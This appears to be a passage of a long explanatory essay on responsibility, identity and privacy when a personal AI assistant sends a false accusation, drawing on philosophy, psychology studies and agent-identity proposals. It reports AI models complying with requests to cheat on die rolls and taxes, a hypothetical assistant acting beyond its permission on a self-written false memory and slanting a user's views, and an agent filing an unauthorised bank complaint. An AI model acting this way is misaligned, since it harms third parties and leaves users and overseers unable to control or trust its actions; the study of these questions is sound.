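| Moral deliberation | A helmet detects other people's emotions for Riku, who can't recognise them | A memory enhancer gives Jari vivid memories of events that never happened |
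| Motivation | A pump releases mood-lifting chemicals when Lisa, who is depressed, tries to act | A "moral enhancer" makes Sari's hard decisions, until she no longer feels moved to do right |

Telakivi and colleagues notice that we describe the two groups differently. We readily say that Riku and his helmet together are a moral agent in situations where Riku alone was not. But we say that Jari is a moral agent whose memory enhancer is getting in his way, not that he and the device together are a defective agent. So we count the device as part of the agent when it helps and as an outside influence when it harms, even if it is equally closely connected in both cases.

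They think this asymmetry may be justified, because if certain capacities make someone a moral agent, whatever provides those capacities is part of that agent. Riku's helmet provides one of these capacities, while Jari's enhancer takes one away.

This is a reasonable way to decide whether someone is a moral agent, but a bad way to attribute particular acts to them. The same assistant may write a hundred considerate replies and one false accusation. If Ana could count it as part of herself when it wrote the replies but as an intruder when it made the accusation, she would get the credit and avoid the blame. We should decide whether the assistant is part of her by its overall effect on her abilities, before we know how a particular message turned out.

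Jari's case is the closest to Ana's, because her assistant also relied on a false memory. But Jari deliberates with his false memories, whereas Ana never saw the one her assistant used. Telakivi and colleagues restrict their argument to devices that aren't autonomous, so it applies better to an afternoon when Ana and the assistant draft together. For such cases, they also ask whether the person knew the risks before adopting the device and could still give it up. Reko might find it hard to make his own plans again after years with the app.

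### "The only one steering"

*Cyborgism*, a 2023 proposal for speeding up AI safety research, recommends a way of working that is supposed to keep the human in control. The human works with a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. *Cyborgism* argues that such a model has no preferences that could direct a long train of thought, so the human has to direct it and is "the only one steering". The human uses an interface called Loom to generate several continuations of a text, prunes those that go wrong and carries on from a good one.

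But the human can only choose from branches that the model has produced. Picking one of four continuations provides at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per character, so the choice provides at most about 2% of the information in a 100-character sentence. Those two bits can still matter more than the rest if they decide whether to accuse someone, and the human also wrote the text that came before. So we can't tell who is steering by counting bits, but the count does show that the claim depends heavily on the model having no direction of its own.

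*Cyborgism* acknowledges a significant risk of building systems in which the human is not the source of agency. One reason it gives is that people's intuitions about agency are neither formalised nor well understood, so researchers would have to rely on their own judgement to notice the problem. Nobody has since produced a test that settles whether the human is the source of agency. The causal test that Kenton and colleagues proposed gives the same result for a perfectly loyal assistant as for a true merger.

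The claim also doesn't extend to most assistants now on sale. Further training has made them more goal-directed, and according to *Cyborgism*, the user then gets everything filtered through the model's preferences. Muse and Dots are designed to pursue tasks with tools, which is close to what *Cyborgism* warns against. *Cyborgism* also warns that people will be tempted to record the human's choices and automate them to save effort. A standing permission similarly lets the assistant make choices that the user used to make.

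### Feeling in control

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the experience of starting one's own actions and affecting the world through them. This sense can be mistaken. People who press a disconnected button at a pedestrian crossing may feel that they changed the lights, while people using a Ouija board push the pointer themselves but feel that something else is moving it.

*The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous theoretical draft, predicts that personalised AI will often make people feel more in control than they are. Earlier experiments suggest that the sense of agency depends partly on how easily a person selects an action, not just on who carries it out. If an assistant does what its user was about to do anyway, the act may therefore feel like the user's own, a state the draft calls proxy agency. In its example, an investor's trading agent has learned from three years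 of her transactions and starts taking advantage of less-informed traders. She could see this in its trades, but she approves them because they look like her usual strategy.

The draft suggests that users may feel too close to what a delegated system does to check it, whereas the usual concern is that delegation makes them feel too distant. It predicts that as a personalised system becomes more automated, users' sense of agency will hold up at first and then drop, and that before the drop they will be slow to override harmful behaviour. These predictions are plausible but untested.

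*Is it Me?* (Zhang, Villa and El Ali, 2026) describes a prototype that could help test such ideas. The user controls an avatar in virtual reality and answers a question aloud. A language model rewrites the answer, and the avatar speaks the result in a clone of the user's voice after a delay of about 11.6 seconds. In the planned experiment, the avatar will repeat the user's view, improve on it or argue for the opposite conclusion. If people still felt that they had authored the answer when the avatar contradicted them, they would have a sense of agency without control over what was said.

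### Asking a machine to cheat

People may also prefer to feel less in control than they are. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had participants watch ten die rolls and report the results. Participants earned one cent per point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reports to a simple program.

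In the first study (597 participants), 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. This fell to about 75% when people had to tell the program exactly what to report for each roll, and to about 50% when they trained it by choosing a set of example reports. Only about 15% were honest when they set the program's goal on a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study (801 participants) let people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were similar.

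The dial may exaggerate the effect, because six of its seven settings counted as at least partly dishonest. But the main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

Someone who turns the dial to profit controls whether the program cheats, though not which rolls it inflates. Ignorance is also a poor excuse. When Köbis and colleagues showed the example reports to a separate group, the most common prediction of what the program would learn from each set was correct. The researchers think the vaguer methods make cheating easier because people don't have to explicitly tell the program to cheat. If so, these participants avoided feeling dishonest while keeping the control that matters for blame.

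Ana's instruction was also vague, but nothing suggests that she wanted a false accusation. We would judge her differently if she had told the assistant to "make the contractor problem go away" and been careful not to ask how.

In the next study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI. They didn't ask for clearly more cheating from the AI than from the human, but the AI complied much more often. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. About half of the humans who received such requests refused, even though obeying would have earned them more.

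Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a task in which participants reported their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The models complied with roughly 60% of requests to declare nothing, well above the human rate. Adding an explicit ban on the particular lie to the end of the user's instructions reduced compliance more than telling the models that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. A model that stops only when someone forbids the exact act is a little like Mele's man, who leaves the house only for a fire. These models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current assistants. But when an AI is more obedient than a human delegate, its user loses a check on bad instructions and has more reason to be careful.

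Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that it can lead people to behave better in a game where a group has to contribute enough to prevent a shared loss. But secrecy may be attractive in itself. In the economic games of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants delegated about 41% of their decisions to a language model when the other players, like Ana's client, couldn't tell.

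### Who gets the credit and the blame

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, studied how others judge a person who gets help from an AI but keeps control. They gave 746 people short stories about a driver with an AI warning system, which either spoke or made the steering wheel vibrate. In some stories the system was switched off. The driver crashed in some stories and avoided a crash in others. Participants rated how responsible the driver and the AI were on a scale from −100 to 100.

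When there was a crash, switching the AI on lowered the driver's rating by 28 points and raised the AI's by 47, though the driver's was still much higher. When the driver avoided a crash, switching the AI on lowered the driver's rating by 43 points and raised the AI's by 137, making the two about equal. It made no difference whether the AI spoke or vibrated. Yet participants also strongly agreed that the AI was a tool.

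In a follow-up with 194 people, the stories all ended in a crash and the warning system had no AI. When this system was switched on, its rating fell by 14 points and the driver's fell by 17, though the driver's drop wasn't statistically significant in the main test. The experiments therefore show fairly clearly that people assign some responsibility to a device when they think it contains AI. They are weaker evidence that the AI label itself reduces the responsibility people assign to the driver, since the driver's rating also fell somewhat without it. Calling a warning system AI doesn't change how much control the driver has, so these judgements don't depend only on control.

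Ana's assistant differs from a warning light partly because it can draw on six years of her messages. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) asked whether people judge a user differently when a model has trained on that user's own writing. Their final sample, surveyed in 2023, was 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Participants read a story about Robin, who skimmed a blog post and then published it. Robin had either written the post without AI, used a standard language model, or used one trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post turned out to be full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

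The table shows how the ratings changed compared with writing without AI. It leaves out Singapore, where a programming error spoiled that comparison.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

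Only the losses of credit with the standard model and the two British increases in blame were statistically significant. Robin got clearly more credit with a personalised model than with a standard one in Britain, America and Singapore, but not in China. Personalisation made little difference to blame, although Chinese participants blamed Robin slightly more for using the personalised model. That difference was no longer significant after Earp and colleagues adjusted for factors such as participants' experience with AI.

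This is almost the reverse of the asymmetry that Telakivi and colleagues describe. A user who counted the AI as part of themselves only when it helped would benefit, but using a standard model reduced Robin's credit without reducing the blame for the harm. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." That seems right for Robin, who looked at the post quickly and chose to publish it, but it is harder to apply to Ana, who never saw the message.

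The extra credit for personalisation also has little to do with control. Robin's earlier work may have made the post better, but it didn't help Robin notice the errors. Similarly, an assistant that sounds like Ana doesn't give her any more control over what it writes tonight.

### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

Ana would regain much of her control if she approved every message, as long as the assistant hadn't already influenced her judgement. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, tested this kind of influence in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about a public issue while an AI suggested biased ways to continue their text. The issues included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and whether felons should be able to vote, according to Science News' *AI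 auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The views participants expressed moved towards the AI's position, both in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards. Most didn't realise this was happening.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had a stronger effect than giving people arguments to read. The researchers attribute this to participants in effect writing the biased views themselves, and earlier research suggests that expressing a view can make people more inclined to hold it. Mor Naaman, the senior author, had seen something similar in an earlier experiment, described in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Naaman said that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

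Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* quotes Williams-Ceci's surprise that neither warning participants beforehand nor telling them about the bias afterwards reduced the shift in their opinions. Warnings have worked better in other settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to change their minds. It was less persuasive when participants had first read that it was biased against their party. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* also found that warnings reduced a biased AI's influence, this time on people classifying fictitious tissue samples. The difference may be because people can recognise an argument or a diagnosis as the AI's and discount it, which is harder when the AI has written half of their own sentence.

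Suppose the assistant spends months suggesting phrases such as "given his billing record" when Ana writes about the contractor. She starts to distrust him, and eventually she reads the accusation, believes it and presses send. This time she has guidance control in the ordinary sense, since she deliberated and would have stopped if she had seen his timesheets. She is responsible, much like someone who repeats a slander from a biased newspaper. But a newspaper reader knows that someone else wrote the article, whereas Ana may think the suspicion is her own, which reduces her blame somewhat.

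Some of the blame may then belong to whoever slanted the suggestions. Ana would find that hard to investigate. *Playing with the dials of belief* notes that people outside the major providers know little about how companies configure their assistants or how often they change the settings.

### A robotic arm with an AI copilot

AI can also give people control they would otherwise lack. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) tested a cap that reads electrical signals from the scalp. Software translates the signals into movements of a cursor or robotic arm, while a second AI system, the copilot, infers what the user is trying to do and helps them do it. All four participants, one of whom was paralysed from the waist down, were faster with the copilot, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting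 User Intent* (2025). The paralysed man took about six and a half minutes to move four blocks to their targets with the copilot, and couldn't complete the task without it.

The paper's supplement also reports a simpler task with one block at a time. The paralysed man succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and in 10 of 32 with it. The other three participants went from 25 successes in 80 attempts to 63 in 80. The researchers had chosen people whose brain signals the software could read well, and had dropped two other paralysed volunteers after a day's testing because their signals weren't clear enough.

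These figures measure participants' actual control better than any survey could, because the researchers told each participant which block to move. They knew what the participant was trying to do and could check whether it happened. Nobody has a comparable record of what Ana intends for each email.

The man and the copilot controlled different parts of the act. He moved the arm towards a block, and the arm picked the block up automatically once it was within 2.54 centimetres of the centre. So choosing the block was his act, even though he couldn't have grasped it alone. This is a real case similar to those in which Telakivi and colleagues think a device enables someone to act.

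The division sometimes failed. On one early trial, when the software also took the direction of his movement into account, the arm picked up the wrong block. He was part of the cause, but he hadn't chosen that block. If the arm made the same kind of mistake in a kitchen and spilled hot coffee on someone, his intention would be a good excuse, unless he knew that the arm often made such mistakes.

The designers also limited what he could intend, because the copilot looked only for small cubes and the crosses that marked their targets. Software that assumes people want the nearest object can succeed more often while leaving them less choice. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* mentions earlier work in which users preferred more control, even though a highly automated system could outperform direct brain control.

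### Pairs that last for years

None of these experiments followed a person and an AI that had worked together for years. The participants in the die-roll studies delegated ten reports, Robin and the drivers were characters in stories, and the people using the brain–computer interface had five sessions within about five weeks. Ana might have become better at predicting her assistant over six years, or she might have stopped reading what it wrote.

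A longer study could measure both her control and her sense of it. With her consent, researchers could put occasional mistakes into drafts awaiting her approval and stop any she missed from reaching a client. They could also give her a private reason to change a reply and see whether the final message reflected it. They would ask her each month how much in control she felt and repeat both tests after every model update. Suppose she caught nine of ten mistakes in the first month and three of ten after a year, but felt equally in control both times. Her approval of a message would then be weak evidence that she had guided it, even if she sincerely told the contractor that she read everything before it went out.

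## Tracing an act to a person

Suppose Ana tells the contractor that her assistant sent the message while she slept, and he asks her to prove it. The email company's records show that the message was sent from her account, on her laptop, in a session she had opened with her password, but they would show the same if she had typed it herself.

Someone with a human assistant rarely has this problem, because the assistant has a separate login or was at least somewhere else at the time. When a person and an AI share one identity, the person can deny a choice they made. If Ana had written the accusation herself in anger, she could later blame the software, and that excuse becomes more believable as more people use assistants like hers. She could also be blamed for something the model did. A third party may even have caused the act. In September 2026, the security researcher Patrick Wardle exposed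 a flaw in Muse's Mac app that could have let malware already on a computer hijack the assistant, according to Vogel. Meta quickly patched it.

Much of the web handles delegation through OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets a calendar app read someone's flight bookings without knowing their airline password. The person approves the request, and the airline issues the app a token, a string of characters that gives access to that data. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth suits agents poorly unless it is changed. The agent either replays the user's token, which amounts to impersonating the user, or gets a permanent key that gives access to far too much. Hiding the password from the agent, as Muse does, protects the password but doesn't show the other side who is acting.

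In October 2026, major financial institutions reported that personal agents were operating inside online accounts, and in one case an agent had called a bank to file a complaint without authorisation. Vogel quotes Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, refusing to let in unvetted outside agents, and the White House adviser David Sacks replying that customers had shared their data willingly. A bank that sees only a customer's login can't tell whether the customer willingly gave an agent access for a particular visit.

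### A separate key for the assistant

The usual remedy is to give the assistant its own identity and have the person sign a permission that links the two. This is one way to create thin identity, and it depends on digital signatures. Each signer uses a secret private key to sign a text. Anyone can then use the signer's public key to check that the signature was made with the matching private key, and the check fails if even one letter of the text has changed since it was signed.

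The steps below mostly follow *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), which extends OAuth and a related login system, OpenID Connect.

1. Ana proves who she is to an identity provider, such as Google, which vouches for her to other services. She has a private key for signing permissions.
2. She registers the assistant with the same provider. It gets its own ID and its own key, and the ID can describe the model and its known limitations.
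3. She signs a permission that names both IDs and states what the assistant may do, when the permission expires and where others can check whether she has withdrawn it.
4. Whenever the assistant acts, it signs the act with its own key and attaches the permission. The service at the other end checks the signatures, the scope and the date, and logs the act.
5. To stop the assistant, Ana revokes the permission, and services that check it then refuse the assistant's requests.

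In short form:

permission = Ana's signature on [Ana's ID, assistant's ID, scope, expiry]

log entry n = assistant's signature on [act, time, permission, hash of entry n − 1]

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text, and in practice any change to the text changes the code. Because each entry contains the hash of the one before, nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, link the records of their proposed registry in a similar way. They point out that only someone who holds an earlier signed copy can detect tampering. If the only copy of Ana's log is on a laptop where she and the assistant can both edit it, either of them could rewrite all of it undetected.

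### Ana's message under the scheme

Suppose Ana signed a permission in March that let the assistant send routine messages to existing clients until the end of the year. The assistant sent the accusation at 2.14 a.m.

| Question | What the records would show |
| --- | --- |
| Whose key signed the message? | The assistant's |
| Who authorised that key? | Ana, in March |
| Was the permission in force at 2.14? | Yes |
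| Did anyone alter the record later? | No, provided someone else holds an earlier copy to compare |
| Did Ana tell the assistant to write it? | Only if the log also contains her instructions |
| Was an accusation a "routine message"? | Open |
| Could Ana have seen the false memory entry? | Open |
| Would the old model have sent the message too? | Open, though the ID could show which model was running |

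This is a big improvement on a shared password, but the answers in the top half depend on how well the keys are kept separate. A signature shows which key was used, but not who used it. An assistant that can click and type on Ana's laptop can use any key that the laptop uses without asking her, so her key should be kept in a chip that signs only after reading her fingerprint. Ana can also misuse the assistant's key by asking the assistant to smear the contractor and later denying that she was involved. The log therefore has to include what she said to the assistant, which makes it a very intimate record. Even then, the log couldn't show whether a suspicion she typed was originally her own.

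Ordinary software can enforce some limits exactly, such as which accounts and files the assistant may use, but it can't enforce "routine" that way. South and colleagues think plain-language instructions are too ambiguous to rely on alone, since a phrase like "private emails" can mean different things in different contexts. They suggest that a language model translate the user's instruction into precise rules, which the user then corrects and approves. For Ana, a useful rule would be that the assistant may write to clients but may not mention anyone else in her contacts. That rule would have stopped the accusation, but she would have had to notice that it was missing from the draft rules, and she hadn't been thinking about contractors.

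The scheme could also have detected the update. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) recommends that an AI system's identifier change whenever its underlying model does. If Ana's permission named the old identifier, it would have stopped matching when the provider replaced the model that evening, and the email service would have rejected the message until she signed again. But her assistant would also stop working after every other update. With a product like Dots, which sends different tasks to different models, she might have to sign several permissions in one morning. Leaving the model out of the identifier would avoid the repeated signing, but the records would then no longer show the change that may have caused the harm.

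All of this also depends on what the client can see. If the client's email program had displayed "sent by Ana's assistant, not reviewed by Ana", the client might have phoned her before taking work away from the contractor. South and colleagues expect verified permissions to reduce the need to rely on apparent authority, which depends on how things looked to outsiders. But if the client could see that the permission covered only routine messages, Ana could more easily argue that nobody should have taken the accusation as hers, and the contractor might lose one way of making her pay.

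### What the proposals assume about Ana

Chan and colleagues started this line of work by proposing IDs for individual instances of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one chat session. Each ID combines an identifier with information such as past incidents or links to other instances that created this one. Two later proposals tie the AI more tightly to a person. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes BAID, a system that checks the user's face and the agent's code. Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which registers each AI system to an identified legal person and checks its acts against a contract that software can read.

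| Proposal | What its designers built or tested | What it assumes about the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chan and colleagues: IDs for instances | Nothing yet; they recommend limited experiments | A company runs the AI for the user and issues the ID |
| South and colleagues: authenticated delegation | A design, illustrated with use cases | The user has an identity provider, authorises the agent at each service and reads the rules |
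| Lin and colleagues: BAID | A prototype, with tests of its speed and blockchain fees | The user enrols a face or other biometric, registers on a blockchain and answers for what the agent does |
| Blycha and colleagues: AULA | A design; simulations are running, but the results aren't out | The user is an organisation, or can act like one, with a written mandate and someone to handle difficult cases |

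The IDs don't suit Ana's assistant well, because the working definition of an instance leaves out memory. One instance wrote the false entry and another, perhaps weeks later, wrote the message, so an investigator would need a link between them. Chan and colleagues also leave to later work how people who run their own models would get IDs. They warn that an attacker could pass off a rogue agent as someone else's, and that an innocent user might then be unable to show what was wrong with the evidence. They therefore don't want IDs to be the only evidence in an investigation, or to be treated as conclusive.

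BAID tries to solve that problem by proving more. Lin and colleagues object that a key proves only that someone has the key, not who is operating the agent or what code it is running. Their system turns the face in front of the camera into a list of 128 numbers, v, and compares it with the stored list, w. The user passes if

(v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖) ≥ τ

where the left side measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, and τ is the threshold for a match. The agent then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that the faces matched without showing them either one. Further proofs establish that the agent's settings match a version on the blockchain and that it carried out each step of the task with the registered code. Each proof includes a check of the one before.

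On an Apple M1 computer, each proof took between 15 and 40 seconds to make and less than a tenth of a second to check. The whole test, with a face check, a settings check and three turns of work, took about 2 minutes and 43 seconds. That delay would be tolerable for a house purchase but tedious for client emails.

A bigger difficulty than speed in Ana's case is that a hurried reader might take the chain of proofs as evidence that she approved the message. If she shows her face at six in the evening and the assistant is still working at 2.14, the chain still begins with her face, but it proves only that she started the session. Lin and colleagues want a fresh check before sensitive operations, which would have held the message until morning, but only if the software classed it as sensitive. Their design also lets a module inside the agent draft each permission and sign it with the owner's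 private key once the face check succeeds, so Ana would have to trust the assistant's own software to show her what she was signing.

BAID would not detect the update if Ana's assistant uses a model on the provider's servers. The code check covers the program that runs the agent, but not the model, whose answers arrive over the internet. BAID can prove that an answer came from, say, OpenAI's server, but not which weights produced it. AULA's credentials can state whether a model is fixed, versioned or attested by its provider, though Blycha and colleagues leave the details to a later paper.

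AULA's larger assumption is that someone will do the legal work. An organisation writes a mandate for each agent, and a component called the legal interlock compares every proposed act with it. The interlock can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a responsible person or forward it to a central system with more information. Blycha and colleagues write mainly for companies, governments and armed forces, which have lawyers and officers to do this work. Ana would probably accept whatever standard mandate her provider offered, so the provider would decide what "routine" meant.

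### Revocation takes time

When Ana finally hears about the accusation, she withdraws the permission. This can't take back the message, and it may not stop the next one immediately, because a service that hasn't been notified of the withdrawal will keep accepting the permission until it expires. That could be months if the permission lasts until December. A one-day permission would limit the delay to a day, but somebody would have to renew it every morning. Automatic renewal would involve no judgement, and a person renewing it by hand would soon do so out of habit.

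Revocation has a similar delay in law. Blycha and colleagues note that it ends an agent's actual authority, but the principal can still be bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith and hasn't heard about the revocation. They would record both when the authority ended and when the software stopped, so that a court could see what happened in between. Revocation would also cancel the credentials of any helper agents the assistant had created. It wouldn't stop an unauthorised copy from running, but services that admit only registered agents would reject it.

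### Approval before consequential acts

The simplest way to connect Ana to an act is to ask her first. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report* that some developers already make users confirm an agent's plan before it acts. Vogel argues that permission to read an inbox shouldn't automatically include permission to send email, and wants safeguards around payments, account access and private information.

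That second list might not cover the accusation, because sending it cost nothing, changed no one's access and revealed no secret. Chan and colleagues identify contacting humans as a high-impact activity, which would cover the accusation but also every other email Ana's assistant sends. A better rule for her would require approval before the assistant sends anything damaging about a third party.

The usual objection is that people approve without reading. South and colleagues call this prompt fatigue, and Meta's executives had the same worry about Muse. As a hypothetical example of why the choice of rule matters, suppose Ana's assistant sends 200 messages a week, four of which say something bad about someone. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, checking every message takes her 100 minutes a week, and she will soon approve messages without reading them. Checking only the four takes two minutes.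 But a model that relied on the false entry may not flag a message that repeats it, so a fixed rule or a different model should choose which messages she checks. Blycha and colleagues propose that a learned overseer may narrow an agent's authority or request another approval, but never widen that authority.

Blycha and colleagues have other partial answers to the objection. Approval covers one exact act, so Ana couldn't approve a summary and find that something else had gone out. A flood of requests leads to narrower permissions or a second approver. The agent also can't create, suppress or avoid a request for approval. This is especially important for a hybrid, because an assistant that controls Ana's screen could otherwise press the button for her. The system also records each approval under a named person. Blycha and colleagues admit that this doesn't prevent careless approval, and they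 compare it to the way the law treats anyone who signs a document.

That comparison is fair only if Ana had a reasonable chance to spot the problem. If the screen shows only a polite message and an "approve" button, her click makes her something like Elish's moral crumple zone, because she takes the blame without gaining any control. She would be in a much better position if the screen also showed that the accusation rested on one note, which the assistant had written itself, and that no message supported it.

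### A chain of people who have to answer

The contractor can know that the assistant's key signed the message without knowing who has to deal with his complaint. Vogel proposes that companies decide, before they release an assistant, who investigates unauthorised actions, who can halt them and how users are compensated. Her organisation had executives work through a simulated crisis at a made-up company. The audit trails had too little detail to reconstruct what an agent had done, the contracts with suppliers didn't cover who answers for an agent's error, and people had assumed that someone was in charge of oversight without appointing anyone.

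Together with a signed permission and a log, her proposal suggests a chain of answerability.

| Who answers | To whom | For what | With which records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | The contractor and the client | What she permitted or approved, and correcting the message | The permission, her instructions and the log |
| The provider | Ana, and the contractor if she can't explain | Which model was running, what the update changed and why the software classed the message as routine | Model versions, test results and approval rules |
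| Any company whose model or agent the provider used | The provider | Its own part of the task | Its own log and the permission it received |

Each of them should have to reply even if the fault lies further along. Otherwise Ana could send the contractor to the provider, which could send him back to her because she accepted its terms.

Tracing an act to a person gets harder when assistants pass work to other agents. *AI Identity* reports that if agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, no production-ready standard lets every service involved trace the authority back to the original person. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) specifies a format for such delegation chains. South and colleagues suggest that the second agent restate its instructions as precise permissions for the user or the first agent to approve, and return a receipt for what it did. If Ana's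 assistant had asked another company's agent to compare the contractor's invoices, such a receipt might have shown whether the mistake started with that agent.

Lin and colleagues want an agent's consequences to be "irrefutably traceable" to its principal. A working chain would make it easier to find Ana, but finding her must not end the inquiry. Even a perfect trace would establish only that the assistant was hers, not that she was careless.

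### How far the tools have got

In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that identity and permission frameworks for agents were still in early development, and that it was too early to tell whether they would be effective or practical at scale. They listed cost, integration with existing systems and resistance to tampering as problems that real deployments would have to solve.

Companies have since gained more tools than individuals have. Blycha and colleagues, writing in November 2026, describe business products that are maturing quickly, such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and an NVIDIA platform that confines each agent to a sealed environment. Salesforce has connected part of NVIDIA's platform to Slack, where a colleague can approve or reject an agent's request for more access. These products can establish that an agent had technical permission, but not on whose legal authority it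 acted. Blycha and colleagues also report that no digital identity framework yet verifies an AI agent. Some banks block outside agents because they can't tell what the customer authorised.

Ana can get part of the benefit before there is a standard. If she gave the assistant its own login and email address, and kept the password to her own account from it, anyone looking into the accusation later could see which of them had sent it. But the two would no longer share an identity, and some clients might start asking to hear from her instead.

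## Inspecting an AI that may be part of someone's mind

To find out why the accusation went out, an investigator has to open the assistant's memory. It contains the false entry about the contractor, but also six years of Ana's messages to friends, doctors and clients. The investigator can treat this memory like any other evidence if it is only a set of records. But if some of it is part of Ana's mind, reading that part intrudes on her thoughts, and editing it changes what she believes.

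### The case for mental privacy

Clowes and colleagues update the example of Otto by putting his notebook online. Anyone who can open the file can learn where he thinks the museum is, without asking him or being near him. The company that stores the file would have the same access to his beliefs in it as Otto does, although people usually assume that they have special access to their own beliefs.

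Editing the file seems even worse than reading it. If an intruder changes "53rd Street" to "43rd Street" while Otto is asleep, Otto wakes up with a different belief. The philosopher Carter counts planting or erasing beliefs this way as manipulation. Carter and Palermos have suggested that destroying a phone that is part of someone's mind could be as wrong as a neurological assault. Vold and Hernández-Orallo think that manufacturers shouldn't update or discontinue a cognitive extender, or access its data, without the user's informed consent.

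Palermos proposes that only the person whose mind is extended should be able to read the external part. Clowes and colleagues find two problems with this rule. First, some resources, such as Wikipedia, are reliable because many people can read and correct them, and would become less reliable if they were private. Second, to obey the rule, a storage company would have to know which files are part of a customer's mind. That depends on how the customer uses them, so the company would have to monitor its customers closely to respect their privacy.

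The law could protect everyone's personal memory files, whether or not they are part of a mind. Nobody would then have to study Ana's habits before protecting her files, though the law would also cover some files that don't need protection, such as shopping lists.

The provider might reply that the assistant is its product and depends on its servers, under terms that Ana accepted. Supporters of embedded cognition can add that property law already protects people's belongings. But owning the storage doesn't give someone the right to read what is in it, just as owning a flat doesn't give a landlord the right to read the tenant's diary. The provider's reply is stronger for the weights, which are the same for all its customers and were never Ana's.

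Ana's claim to privacy is weakest for the false entry, because she had never seen it. But anyone tracing its source has to search her own messages, where her claim is strongest.

Even a strong claim wouldn't let Ana refuse all questions. A court can usually make witnesses testify about what they remember, although it can't look inside their heads. If she insists that the memory is part of her mind, she can hardly also say that the accusation came from someone else's software, so she would need an excuse more like the sleepwalker's.

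### What the law protects

In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It covers brain recordings and other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance. Under the recommendation, governments should require an explicit opt-in or another legal basis before anyone collects, changes or shares such data. Glasses and earbuds with neural sensors should have a simple way to opt out.

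Ana's messages probably reveal more about her moods than her skin does, so a broad reading of the recommendation might cover them. But a guide to it by the Canadian, German and British commissions for UNESCO doesn't list chat records among its examples. The recommendation is also non-binding (UN News, 2025), although it addresses companies as well as governments (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*).

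When someone has a brain implant, a language model may have to guess what a signal means. *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* (Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov, 2026) gives the example of a pattern associated with frustration, which could mean that the user needs help, wants to do something else or is in physical discomfort. If the log shows only one fluent sentence, an investigator might mistake the model's guess for the person's thought.

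American courts have dealt with the narrower question of whether people can keep their conversations with an AI out of a legal case. In *United States v. Heppner*, prosecutors accused a businessman of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Once he knew he was a target, he used Anthropic's Claude to work out possible defences, though his lawyers hadn't asked him to. The FBI later searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

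In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read Heppner's exchanges with Claude. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defendant's Own AI Legal Research Isn't Protected by Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026) reprints much of the opinion. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff also held that the exchanges weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. He held that the work product doctrine, a separate rule that protects material prepared for litigation, didn't apply because Heppner had acted on his own. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

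A federal court in Michigan reached a different result the same month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, where the plaintiff represented herself. According to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*, the judge regarded her chats with an AI as her "internal analysis and mental impressions", which the other side couldn't demand to see. The court called AI platforms "tools, not persons", according to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, so telling them something is not the same as telling an opponent. The judges in *Amazon v. Perplexity* used almost the same words when they treated the user as the one who acted. Treating Ana's AI as a tool may therefore give her more privacy as well as more responsibility.

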